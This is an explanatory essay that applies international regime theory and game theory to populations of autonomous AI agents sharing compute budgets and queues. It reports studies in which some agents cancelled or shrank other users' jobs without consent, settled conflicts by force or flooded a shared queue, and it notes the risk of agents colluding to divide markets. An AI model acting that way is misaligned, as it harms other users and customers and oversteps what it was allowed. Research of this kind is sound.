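# What international regime theory predicts about order among many autonomous AI agents

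## Regimes, anarchy and populations of AI agents

Regime theory is a body of work in international relations, written mainly from the 1970s onwards, that tries to explain when states form shared rules, what sustains those rules and when they break down. No government stands above states, yet they trade, fly aircraft across borders and divide up the radio spectrum under common rules that most of them keep most of the time. Some AI agents (systems built on language models that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction) now meet under similar conditions. They work for different owners and draw on the same resources, often with no central arbiter above them that can settle disputes and enforce its decisions.

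*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Four researchers each give an agent a batch of computing jobs to run overnight on one cluster. The 92 jobs need about 288 million output tokens, the units in which providers meter the text a model produces, but the shared budget is 100 million. One user, Nadia, needs her results for a launch decision on Monday, while another, Rosa, can wait until Friday, and each tells only her own agent. All the jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Almost every job needs about fifteen hours, so almost none would finish. The budget would cover all forty of Nadia's jobs and five of the ten that belong to a third user, Viktor, if the rest stopped at the outset.

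The cluster's written policy sets the budget, a rate limit and a deadline. It does not rank the users by priority, and it allows any agent to cancel any job, with a log recording who did so. The agents have to work out any other rules themselves or do without them. Over 25 scenarios with four to sixteen users, agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value when they ran on Claude Opus 5 and 12% on Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving every user achieved 64% on Opus 5 and 32% on Sonnet 5. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually ended with a higher total than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a rule against it might protect individual users but lower the group's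 total.

Similar settings appear in *SCARCE* (2026), where coding agents bid from private budgets for places in one execution queue, and in *CalBench* (2026), where agents with private calendars must agree on meeting times. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a coordination protocol, notes that two widely used agent protocols do not cover such settings because they assume a single principal, a person or organisation that owns and answers for every agent involved. For example, when two legal teams' agents draft one contract, neither team has authority over the other's agent.

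### What counts as a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the "implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar framework for trade, illustrates the four parts. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct, in this case that open and non-discriminatory trade is good. Norms are general standards of rights and obligations. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, describes GATT's norms as requiring members to treat one another without discrimination, reciprocate concessions and move towards freer trade over time. Rules are specific instructions or prohibitions, such as the provisions that let industrial countries charge lower tariffs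 on goods from poorer ones. Decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of making and carrying out collective choices, which in GATT included long negotiating rounds.

Keohane doubted that anyone could separate norms from rules cleanly. He treated the core of a regime as the injunctions that are specific enough for an observer to spot a violation and important enough to affect conduct. Krasner put more weight on principles and norms. He counted new rules as a change within a regime, but new principles or norms as a change of regime. The lower tariffs for poorer countries show why it is hard to judge from outside which kind of change has occurred. Rich governments called them a temporary departure from equal treatment, while speakers for the Third World saw in them a new principle, redistribution.

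A hypothetical regime for the agents on the cluster could rest on the principle that tokens should go where they do the most good, and the norm that no agent touches another's jobs without asking. A rule would cap each user's workers until midnight, and the procedure for changing the cap would be a vote by message. Such a regime would contain much more than the policy file the agents started with.

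A regime requires more than regular behaviour. Krasner, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, excludes conduct that follows from short-run interest alone. On this view, the restraints that the powers observed in the Korean War were not a regime, because they rested on short-term calculations and changed when interests and power changed. AI agents produce regularities that are even further from a regime. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on one Claude model came online together to write a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. They had not agreed to do so. They were near-copies responding alike to the same prompt, and no agent had grounds to object if another chose a different name. Some scholars define regimes more loosely. Oran Young, as Krasner reports, argued that any lasting pattern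 of behaviour creates expectations, and that people come to rebuke those who depart from it. Rebuke matters even on Young's account, and an observer can look for it.

Treaties and organisations differ from regimes too. An agreement is often a one-off bargain, and a regime makes such bargains easier to reach. A regime can also exist without a treaty. Before 1939 a handful of international oil companies divided up markets under a norm against competition. Keohane notes that the norm survived the Second World War in the companies' practice, although governments failed to replace it with an intergovernmental regime. An organisation is a body with staff and offices, which may administer a regime or oversee rules that nobody follows. Similarly, a published protocol for AI agents is not a regime until the agents expect one another to follow it.

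### Anarchy

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority above the actors can enforce agreements. States have no government above them, so each ultimately relies on its own means, which the theorist Kenneth Waltz called self-help. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, since many orderly arrangements exist under it and governments often fail to prevent disorder.

Anarchy can also hold in some matters and not others. On the cluster, software enforces the rate limit on everyone, but nothing enforces a promise by Rosa's agent to wait until Friday, so regime theory applies to the promise.

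Rules are useful only where interests partly conflict. Keohane calls it harmony when each actor, pursuing its own ends, happens to further everyone else's. If the budget had been 300 million tokens, the four agents would have been close to harmony and would have needed no rule about priority. At the other extreme, Krasner holds that regimes are irrelevant where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cooperation, in Keohane's usage, falls between these extremes and requires actors to adjust their behavior to what others want.

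Scholars developed regime theory with governments in mind. Haggard and Simmons, in *Theories of international regimes*, trace the interest in regimes to dissatisfaction with older theories, which struggled to explain cooperation among the advanced industrial states. The oil companies show that the concept can apply to actors other than states. Applying it to AI agents extends it further, which few authors have done explicitly, and agents differ from states in ways that may matter. For instance, an owner can copy or retrain them. Predictions about agents based on regime theory are therefore inferences from claims about states, and they need their own evidence.

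### Problems that rules can solve

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of partly conflicting interests. Two actors, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each an average of 1.5, which is still less than 2. A promise to cooperate changes nothing by itself, because each can still get 3 by defecting if the other keeps the promise.

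The same structure appears in larger groups. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort and share an error log, and each unit spent on the log gives every agent half a unit of benefit. If all contribute, each ends with 2. If none does, each keeps its 1. An agent that holds back while the other three contribute ends with 2.5, and an agent that contributes alone ends with 0.5. Each agent therefore does better by holding back, whatever the others do, even though this reduces the group's total.

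A common-pool resource is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys, such as a fishery or the cluster's token budget. The cluster closely resembles a fishery because crowding wastes part of the stock. When total demand exceeds the rate limit, the scheduler discards half-finished output and bills for producing it again.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two reasons why self-interested states might give up deciding alone. One is a coordination problem, in which the actors mainly want to avoid a clash and more than one arrangement would work. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if they use the same message format and 0 if they do not. Once they have settled on a format, an agent that switches drops from 2 to 0 at once, whatever anyone does in response. Stein calls a rule self-enforcing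 only if breaking it brings an immediate loss that comes from the breach itself, not from later retaliation. Actors may still disagree about which arrangement to adopt if each does better under a different one.

In a collaboration problem, by contrast, an actor gains by breaking the rule while others keep it. In the table above, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Stein concludes that collaboration needs more formal arrangements, with ways to detect cheating and secure compliance.

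Oil pollution from ships is a well-documented collaboration problem. Tankers used to wash out their tanks with sea water and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker discharged about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way. States agreed to limit discharges and also required owners to fit certain equipment. Although owners had strong economic incentives to violate both rules, Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found far higher compliance with the equipment rule among the same countries over the same years. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has the equipment, while a discharge far out at sea may go unseen. Compliance in a collaboration problem therefore depends a good deal on which act the rule regulates.

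AI agents can fail at coordination as well. In an experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), nine agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in total. If every agent picks at random with the same probability, the group can expect at most 7.40 completions, so agreeing on who uses which service would do better. With Sol and Gemini models, groups whose members all received the same random number did markedly worse than groups whose members received different ones, although both kinds of group chose each service at nearly the same overall rate. Identical agents with identical information tended to make the same choice and overcrowd a service. The shortfall seems to come more from the agents' similarity than from greed, and punishing agents would not obviously help.

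Krasner doubted that a bare coordination rule should be called a regime, since it may not rest on any principle or norm. Stein did not think a regime needed principles, and cited OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, as a regime without them. AI agents will often face coordination and collaboration problems together. On the cluster, choosing an order of priority is largely a coordination problem, because almost any order is better than none, but keeping to it is a collaboration problem for the agent whose user came last.

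### Possible outcomes and how to tell them apart

The table lists four conditions that a population of agents without an arbiter could end up in, with the measurements that would help an observer recognise each.

| Outcome | What it would look like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One stable regime | Most agents in an area keep to one set of rules and expect others to do so | Rate of violations; whether other agents object or retaliate; whether the rules survive new members and changed payoffs |
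| Several overlapping regimes | Groups keep different rules for the same subject, with none ranked above the others | Number of distinct rule sets; how many agents fall under more than one; how often the rules contradict one another |
| Lasting conflict | Agents go on obstructing one another, or disputes reopen soon after they end | Rate of interference; how disputes end, and for how long |
| Collapse | The shared stock runs out, or the system stops serving anyone | Stock remaining; work completed as a share of the best possible |

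Some of these measures are already in use. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. Across 120 episodes per model, it recorded whether each conflict ended by force, by passivity, by truce or not at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. A truce is only an agreement in Krasner's sense. An observer could call it a regime only after seeing the same agents, or new ones, apply its terms to the next dispute.

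Collapse is easier to recognise, as in another of Anthropic's experiments, where agents competing for a job queue with limited bandwidth flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, roughly one in 20,000.

Total output doesn't show how benefits are divided, so Paliskara and colleagues also computed an evenness index for the four-user scenarios, which equals 1 when all four users do equally well and 0.25 when one user gets everything. A stable order scoring near 0.25 would differ greatly from one scoring near 1, even with the same total output. Low conflict can also be misleading. As the teams on the cluster grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%, so a low count of violations in a team like that would mostly reflect inactivity.

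## The view that self-interested agents can build rules without a ruler

Institutionalists, one school within regime theory, hold that actors without a central arbiter can reach a stable regime even if each cares only about its own results. Robert Keohane developed this argument in the early 1980s, as the United States was losing the dominance under which it had built the postwar trade and monetary rules. Realists explain world politics by the power and self-interest of states. Many of them thought that lasting cooperation needed a hegemon, one actor strong enough to supply or impose rules for the rest, so they had reason to expect the postwar rules to decay. Keohane accepted their premise that states are rational egoists but tried to show that their pessimism did not follow from it.

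In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) objected that the theory of hegemons dealt only with the supply of regimes and left out why governments would want them. He argued that governments want them because regimes help them strike bargains that would otherwise fail.

### Why good bargains fail

The argument starts from a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase. Keohane illustrates it with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each $5,000 better off. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory pays the $10,000. The soot stops either way, and the law affects only who pays.

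Coase's result requires clear legal liability, perfect information and no transaction costs (the costs of organising, negotiating and paying for a deal). States meet none of these conditions. Keohane therefore inverted the theorem, arguing that a regime is useful to the extent that it makes up for missing law, poor information or high transaction costs. A regime can do little about missing law, because any state can repudiate its obligations, but it can do much more about information and transaction costs.

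Critics of Coase showed that even with no transaction costs, there may be no stable agreement among more than two parties, because some member of every coalition can do better in another. This may matter more for AI agents than for governments, since agents can exchange offers in seconds at almost no cost. A group of them could keep renegotiating until the resource they were bargaining over ran out.

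### What a regime supplies

Regimes take effort to negotiate. Keohane expects them only where making separate agreements would take more effort than setting up common rules and making the same agreements under them. Suppose a group of AI agents needs ten messages to settle each dispute over a queue from scratch, but three under standing rules, and that agreeing on the rules takes 140 messages. The rules save seven messages per dispute, so it takes twenty disputes to make up for the initial 140.

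Common rules are more useful when the issues in an area affect one another. A government may be able to cut industrial tariffs without harming its economy only if others cut agricultural tariffs, so separate deals on the two would interfere with each other. Keohane calls the number and importance of issues in an area its issue density, and predicts more demand for regimes where issue density is high. By extension, AI agents that share a queue, a budget and a codebase should have more use for general rules than agents that interact only for a single purchase.

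Information matters most in this account. Keohane borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are faulty but buyers do not, so buyers offer less than a good car is worth, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Governments are similarly unsure whether a partner will keep its word. A regime gives them a standard and a forum for judging one another's conduct, and its secretariat can supply the same facts to everyone.

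Governments that leak can make better partners than secretive ones, because outsiders can see how committed their officials are. The equivalent for an AI agent might be an owner who lets other parties read its instructions and logs. That could make the agent's promises easier to believe, but it could also reveal the highest price it would pay.

Regimes also link issues. Under GATT, a discriminatory deal between two countries became a breach of general rules, and those rules justified retaliation. A country that cheated therefore risked more than the one deal. Linkage also lets a party concede on one issue in return for a gain on another. It works less well across regimes, because different ministries usually handle them and a ministry that would lose from a bargain has little reason to support it.

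Members of a regime can also help one another without agreeing on what specifically they will get in return. Keohane calls this a norm of generalised commitment. It is useful in a currency crisis, for example, when there is no time to put together a package of concessions that benefits everyone.

All these devices give future dealings more weight in present decisions. Political scientists call this weight the shadow of the future. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) describes a direct way to increase it, which is to split one large exchange into many small ones. Two parties trading a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars can arrange a series of deliveries and payments. Either party would then gain little by taking one instalment without giving anything in return, and would lose the rest of the trade.

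### The arithmetic of repeated dealings

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how likely another round must be for self-interested agents to keep cooperating. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the earlier example these were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose each agent cooperates until its partner defects, and always defects after that.

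An agent that always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 1/2. At δ = 0.8, which means five rounds on average, steady cooperation yields 10 and defection yields 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperation yields about 2.9 and defection about 3.4, so a self-interested agent defects.

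Linkage can also deter cheating on other matters. At δ = 0.8, where the margin is 3, an agent will forgo any gain smaller than 3 from cheating on an unrelated, one-off matter if doing so would end cooperation here.

Punishment does not have to be permanent to deter defection. Under tit for tat, a simple form of direct reciprocity, an agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Against this partner, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 3, then 0, then 2 in each later round. At δ = 0.8, its discounted total is 9.4, less than the 10 it would get by always cooperating.

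The calculation depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. In a known last round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Oye thinks this matters little for states, because governments rarely know when their dealings will end. But AI agents often do know, as did the agents on the shared computing cluster, whose written policy included a deadline. Keohane, following the political scientist Russell Hardin, doubts that ordinary players would reason all the way back to the first round, but agents built on capable models might.

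Cooperation can also start in a hostile population. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, studied a population whose members play the repeated game in pairs, without a central authority. Keohane reports Axelrod's finding that cooperation can emerge among pure egoists if enough cooperators start together. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.8, two agents playing tit for tat earn 10 each, two constant defectors earn 5 each, and an agent playing tit for tat against a constant defector earns 4. A small group of newcomers playing tit for tat therefore does better than the defectors around it if more than a sixth of the newcomers' games are with one another.

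### Changing partners and larger groups

Many AI agents will deal with each partner only once, so a cheated partner will have no chance to retaliate. The deterrent then has to come from reputation, which is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches new partners.

Suppose an agent meets a new partner in every round, and each later partner learns of its defections with probability p. Partners who know defect against it, leaving it with 1. The others cooperate, and it takes 3. A constant defector expects 3 in the first round and 3 − 2p in each later one. At δ = 0.8 the later rounds carry a total weight of 4, so constant defection is worth

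3 + 4(3 − 2p) = 15 − 8p.

Steady cooperation is still worth 10. Defection is worth 15 if no later partner learns of it and 7, as with a fixed partner, if they all do. Cooperation is the better choice only if p is at least 0.625, so news of a defection must reach about five in eight later partners.

For any δ, the condition is p ≥ (T − R)/[δ(T − P)], which here means that δ times p must be at least 1/2. Longer dealings can make up for some gaps in monitoring, but however long they go on, at least half of later partners must hear of a defection.

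False reports weaken the incentive to cooperate as much as missing ones do. If each later partner wrongly believes with probability q that an honest agent has defected, steady cooperation is worth 10 − 8q. It beats constant defection only if p exceeds q by at least 0.625. A reporting system that catches 80% of defectors but falsely accuses 30% of honest agents would fail this test.

Larger groups make the problem worse. If 100 agents meet at random and share no information, an agent that cheats its partner has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting that partner next. Oye adds that a larger group has more trouble finding and negotiating a common interest, and is more likely to include someone who cares little about the future or cannot tell cooperation from defection. Retaliation can also hit the wrong parties.

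In the earlier example of the shared error log, if one of the four agents stops contributing, the other three still end with 1.5 each instead of 2. If they also stop in order to punish it, they fall to 1, so they do better by tolerating the free rider, and it may count on that. A penalty that falls only on the offender, such as cutting off its access to the log, avoids this problem. Oye sees setting up such penalties and clearly defining breaches as main uses of regimes in large groups. States can also cooperate in smaller groups, but the gains are usually smaller, and this often leaves outsiders somewhat worse off.

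### Cooperation is possible but not assured

The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, limits what repetition can explain. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest the others could force on it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium, but constant defection is also one at any value of δ, because an agent that cooperates while everyone else always defects gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later.

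Sufficiently patient agents could also sustain an unequal arrangement. Suppose A always cooperates while B defects in every third round. A averages 1.33 per round and B averages 2.33, and both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. A long future therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine whether the agents will cooperate or on whose terms.

Keohane did not claim that regimes must appear whenever they would be useful. To explain an institution by its benefits, a scholar has to show either that its makers foresaw those benefits or that competition eliminated the alternatives. States rarely disappear, so explanations of their institutions depend on foresight. Competition could play a larger part among AI agents, because owners can quickly drop agents that perform badly. But owners would select agents that get good results for them, and these may include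 agents that exploit a group.

Cooperation also depends on past cooperation. Keohane drew on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among firms, in which communication and cooperation reinforce each other and firms can settle at a high or a low level of both. Firms need much better conditions to rise from the low level to the high one than to stay at the high one. This supports the claim that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and helps explain why the postwar trade and monetary organisations outlived the American dominance that produced them.

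Repetition can make cooperation less likely in some games. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Oye points out that a driver who expects to play again may refuse to swerve in order to build a reputation for not swerving. Two AI agents could be in a similar position if each holds a lock the other needs. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, therefore argue that the success of reciprocity depends on how issues connect and on the institutions in which the parties negotiate.

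### Evidence from oil tankers, and an objection

Mitchell found that tankers obeyed the equipment rule far better than the discharge limits, which supports the emphasis on monitoring. A captain could break a discharge limit alone, but an owner who wanted to leave out the equipment needed a shipbuilder, a certifying body and an insurer to agree, and port authorities could still detain the ship. In the terms used above, p was close to 1 for missing equipment and often close to 0 for a discharge.

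*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warned against reading too much into high compliance with treaties. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may prefer those that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States tend to gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these agreements need stronger enforcement.

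The δ condition shows why. Suppose a deeper agreement raises R from 2 to 2.5, but also raises T from 3 to 6 and lowers S from 0 to −2, while P stays at 1. The minimum δ for cooperation then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Partners with δ = 0.6 could keep the shallow agreement but not the deep one, so an observer couldn't use their perfect compliance with the first to predict whether they would comply with the second.

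Only part of this objection applies to the tanker case. The required equipment included separate tanks for ballast water, which took up cargo space and brought the owner little in return, so the rule was not shallow for owners. But the case does not show that rules work without enforcement, since the power to detain ships helped make the equipment rule effective. Individual states exercised that power in their own ports, without a world authority above them.

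The objection applies to AI agents. The Claude Opus 5 agents on the shared cluster never interfered with one another's jobs, so a rule against interference would have had perfect compliance and changed nothing. To measure a rule's effect, an experimenter needs a comparison group without the rule.

### Proposals for AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a diagnosis close to Keohane's. It points out that agents can come into conflict even if each is aligned with the people it serves, because those people's interests may diverge. The causes of failure it lists include private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments or building trust. Its suggested remedies include institutions, monitoring that protects privacy, and ways for agents to inspect or simulate one another. Simulation has no close counterpart in diplomacy, because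 a government cannot run a copy of its negotiating partner to see whether that partner would keep a promise.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that would tie actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and remedy harm. Identification matters a great deal in the reputation model, where p is the chance that a later partner learns of a defection. If an agent can return under a new name after each defection, p falls to zero however good the records are.

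Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training alone can make agents reliable, and want to change the agents' incentives to make compliance each agent's best choice. Their central device is a governance graph, a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence reaches reviewers. It includes roles for enforcing norms with sanctions and rewards.

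Keohane explained how the members of a system might build rules for themselves, whereas in these proposals people would design much of the structure and supply it to the agents. A governance graph with its own enforcers comes close to a central arbiter. If it worked, it would show that institutions can change what agents do, but not that agents can create institutions without help.

Keohane stressed that a regime's rules can benefit its members while harming outsiders, as a cartel's do. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a separate type of failure, and Pierucci and colleagues warn that trading agents may learn to divide up markets. Low prices for customers may depend on such agents failing to cooperate.

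### Predictions for AI agents

Keohane, Oye and Axelrod wrote about states or about egoists in general. Extended to AI agents, their arguments yield predictions that experimenters can test:

1. Agents should cooperate more when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P) than when it is below, and less as a known last round approaches.
2. When partners change, cooperation should depend on accurate records of past conduct and on identities that agents cannot discard.
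3. Agents should keep rules about visible acts better than rules about hidden ones, even if both are equally tempting to break.
4. Cooperation should weaken as groups grow, but less so where members can penalise one offender without harming the rest.
5. Agents with many connected dealings should develop more general rules than agents that meet over isolated matters.
6. A working regime should survive some worsening of the conditions that produced it, while a group stuck in conflict should need a large improvement to get out.

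Testing the theory requires experiments that change the flow of information, the available sanctions or δ while keeping the model and the payoffs the same. Cooperation alone would not confirm the theory. If agents cooperate just as readily in a single meeting with a stranger, the cause is more likely to be their training than the expectation of future interactions. Conflict above the threshold would not refute the theory either, because mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

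## The view that order needs a dominant agent

Rules take effort to set up and enforce, and each member of a large group can hope others will do the work. According to hegemonic stability theory, a group without a central arbiter is most likely to get stable rules if one member is strong enough to supply or impose them. Three American scholars developed the theory in the 1970s, around the time the monetary system the United States had built after the Second World War collapsed. Keohane, who disagreed with the theory, named it in 1980.

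### Benevolent and coercive hegemons

The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the first version of this view in *The World in Depression* (1973). *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) recounts that Kindleberger thought the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to imports, make long-term loans abroad in bad times, and supply short-term credit in a crisis. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", even though that country could bear more than its share of the cost, since others would enjoy the stability whether or not they helped.

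Robert Gilpin gave the dominant state more selfish motives. In 1975 he agreed that an open world economy needs a power to manage it, but he later argued that the strongest members of any system shape its rules to suit themselves. In his account, rising powers then try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose from the change.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, asked which states would want open trade. A large, advanced economy depends less on trade than a small one, and its workers can move between industries more easily. It would therefore suffer less if trade stopped, which makes its threats to stop trading more credible. It can reward others with access to its market, or punish them by withholding grants and undercutting their exports elsewhere. Krasner considered military force an inefficient way to change economic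 policy, although strong states have used it against much weaker ones.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes two strands of the theory. In one, a benevolent hegemon pays for public goods that everyone wants, while in the other, a coercive hegemon imposes rules that suit it and may make the other states pay. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, draw a related distinction about what the other states want. In Kindleberger's account, they all want an open and stable economy but fail to provide it. In Gilpin's and Krasner's accounts, some states may refuse a deal that would make them richer because it would strengthen a rival even more.

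American policy in the 1940s and 1950s combined the two. The United States supported GATT and tolerated Japanese import restrictions, partly to keep Japan on its side in the Cold War. But Keohane notes that during and just after the Second World War it also controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its control over Middle Eastern oil. Both made it harder for Britain to resist American plans, which included ending the trade preferences within its empire.

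### Who pays for a public good

The economist Mancur Olson supplied the reasoning behind the benevolent version in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a public good is worth a total of 100 to a group and costs 30 to supply. An actor that receives 40% of the benefit gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost. If ten actors share the benefit equally, each receives 10 and would lose 20 by supplying the good alone. If each waits for someone else to act, the group misses a net gain of 70.

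In general, an actor with a share s of the total benefit B will pay the whole cost C if sB is greater than C. In this example, the actor needs a share above 30%. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member meets this condition.

The largest actor in a privileged group often gets a disproportionately small share of the net gain. Here the others receive 60 and contribute nothing, so the actor with 40% of the benefit gets only a seventh of the net gain. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) used similar reasoning to explain why larger members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs. The European members were nearer the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone, so one might have expected them to make the greater effort.

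A coercive hegemon would reverse the division. If it could force the others to pay the 30, it would keep its 40 and they would share the remaining 30. It could even take 60 from them, pay the cost out of that and keep the entire net gain of 70, leaving them no worse off than without the good. The total gain is the same in every case, so we cannot infer who benefits from order just because a dominant actor brings it about.

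### Two centuries of trade

Krasner tested the theory on trade since 1820, using tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. The theory fit three of the six periods he examined.

| Period | Strongest trading power | What happened to trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, slipping | Closed modestly | Yes |
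| 1900–1913 | Britain, slipping further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | United States, slipping | Opened further | No |

Britain used both rewards and force in the first period. It began lowering its trade barriers in the 1820s, before any other state, and gave foreign grain growers access to its market when it abolished the Corn Laws in 1846. It also forced India into the world economy. France signed a treaty in 1860 that removed most barriers to trade with Britain, mainly because Louis Napoleon wanted good relations with London, and many similar treaties followed. But Britain could not entice or compel the United States to lower its tariffs, which stayed high throughout the period.

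This view fits 1880–1900 less well than it seems to. Britain's lead over the United States in income per head fell from 30% to 5%, but its share of world trade remained more than twice that of the next largest trader, so whether it was losing its dominance depends on the measure. The new tariffs also had a more direct cause in the cheap grain that railways had begun to bring from the American Midwest to European markets.

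The interwar years, which inspired Kindleberger's theory, are evidence against Krasner's. The United States came out of the First World War as the strongest economy but raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner thought it debatable whether the country was strong enough to open the system. In the late 1920s, the US share of world trade was 26% larger than its nearest rival's, whereas Britain's lead in the late nineteenth century had been about 100%. Kindleberger could answer that the United States was unwilling to lead. But if willingness matters separately from strength, an observer cannot tell from an actor's size alone whether it will supply order.

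Krasner explained the cases that did not fit the theory as delayed reactions. States adopt a policy after a crisis and keep it until another crisis makes it unworkable, because the policy strengthens the groups that profit from it. In Britain, for example, bankers and exporters who had grown rich under free trade resisted trade barriers long after the country's lead had shrunk. In the United States, congressional committees gave a hearing to almost any industry that wanted protection. The amendment is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any gap between power and policy could count as a delay.

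Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned in the 1970s that American decline would lead to instability and closed markets. Webb and Krasner later found that trade had continued to grow faster than output and that the decline had stopped. The American share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, but was still about 40% in 1986. The open trading system therefore survived a large fall in American strength, but whether it could survive without the United States was never tested.

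The evidence from monetary systems is just as mixed. Cohen reports that the economic historian Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the interwar system and the postwar dollar system, and found evidence both for and against the theory. All these tests draw on just two hegemons, Britain and the United States, so they can't separate the effect of dominance from the effects of everything else the two countries had in common.

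### Small groups can replace a hegemon

Snidal objected that both strands of the theory assume that the goods at stake are public and that states cannot act collectively to supply them. If states can act collectively, a hegemon is only one of several possible suppliers.

In the example of the good that costs 30, four of the ten equal actors together receive 40. If they split the cost, each pays 7.5 and gains a net 2.5. The other six still get 10 each for nothing, so each of the four would rather be among them. But if one of the four left, the other three would only break even and could credibly refuse to go on. The one who left would then lose its 2.5. The economist Thomas Schelling called a set of actors that can make their contributions depend on one another in this way a k-group.

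The actors still have to settle which four of them should contribute. Ten actors can form 210 different groups of four, and each actor prefers a group that leaves it out. A single actor with a 40% share does not have this problem. Near-identical AI agents might find this problem particularly hard to solve, because they tend to make the same choice when they have the same information.

A hegemon's decline need not harm anyone. Suppose its share falls from 40% to 25% while one rival's rises to 25%. Neither would now supply the good alone, but if they split the cost, each gains 10, as the hegemon did before. Snidal's formal models show that the group can end up even better off than at the height of the hegemon's power. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered Snidal's defence of this conclusion ill-founded but supported the conclusion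 with a different model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that something similar happened in the mid-1970s, when a group of great powers took over the American role. On this account, such a group needs an institution that makes collaboration possible, as well as strength and worldwide interests.

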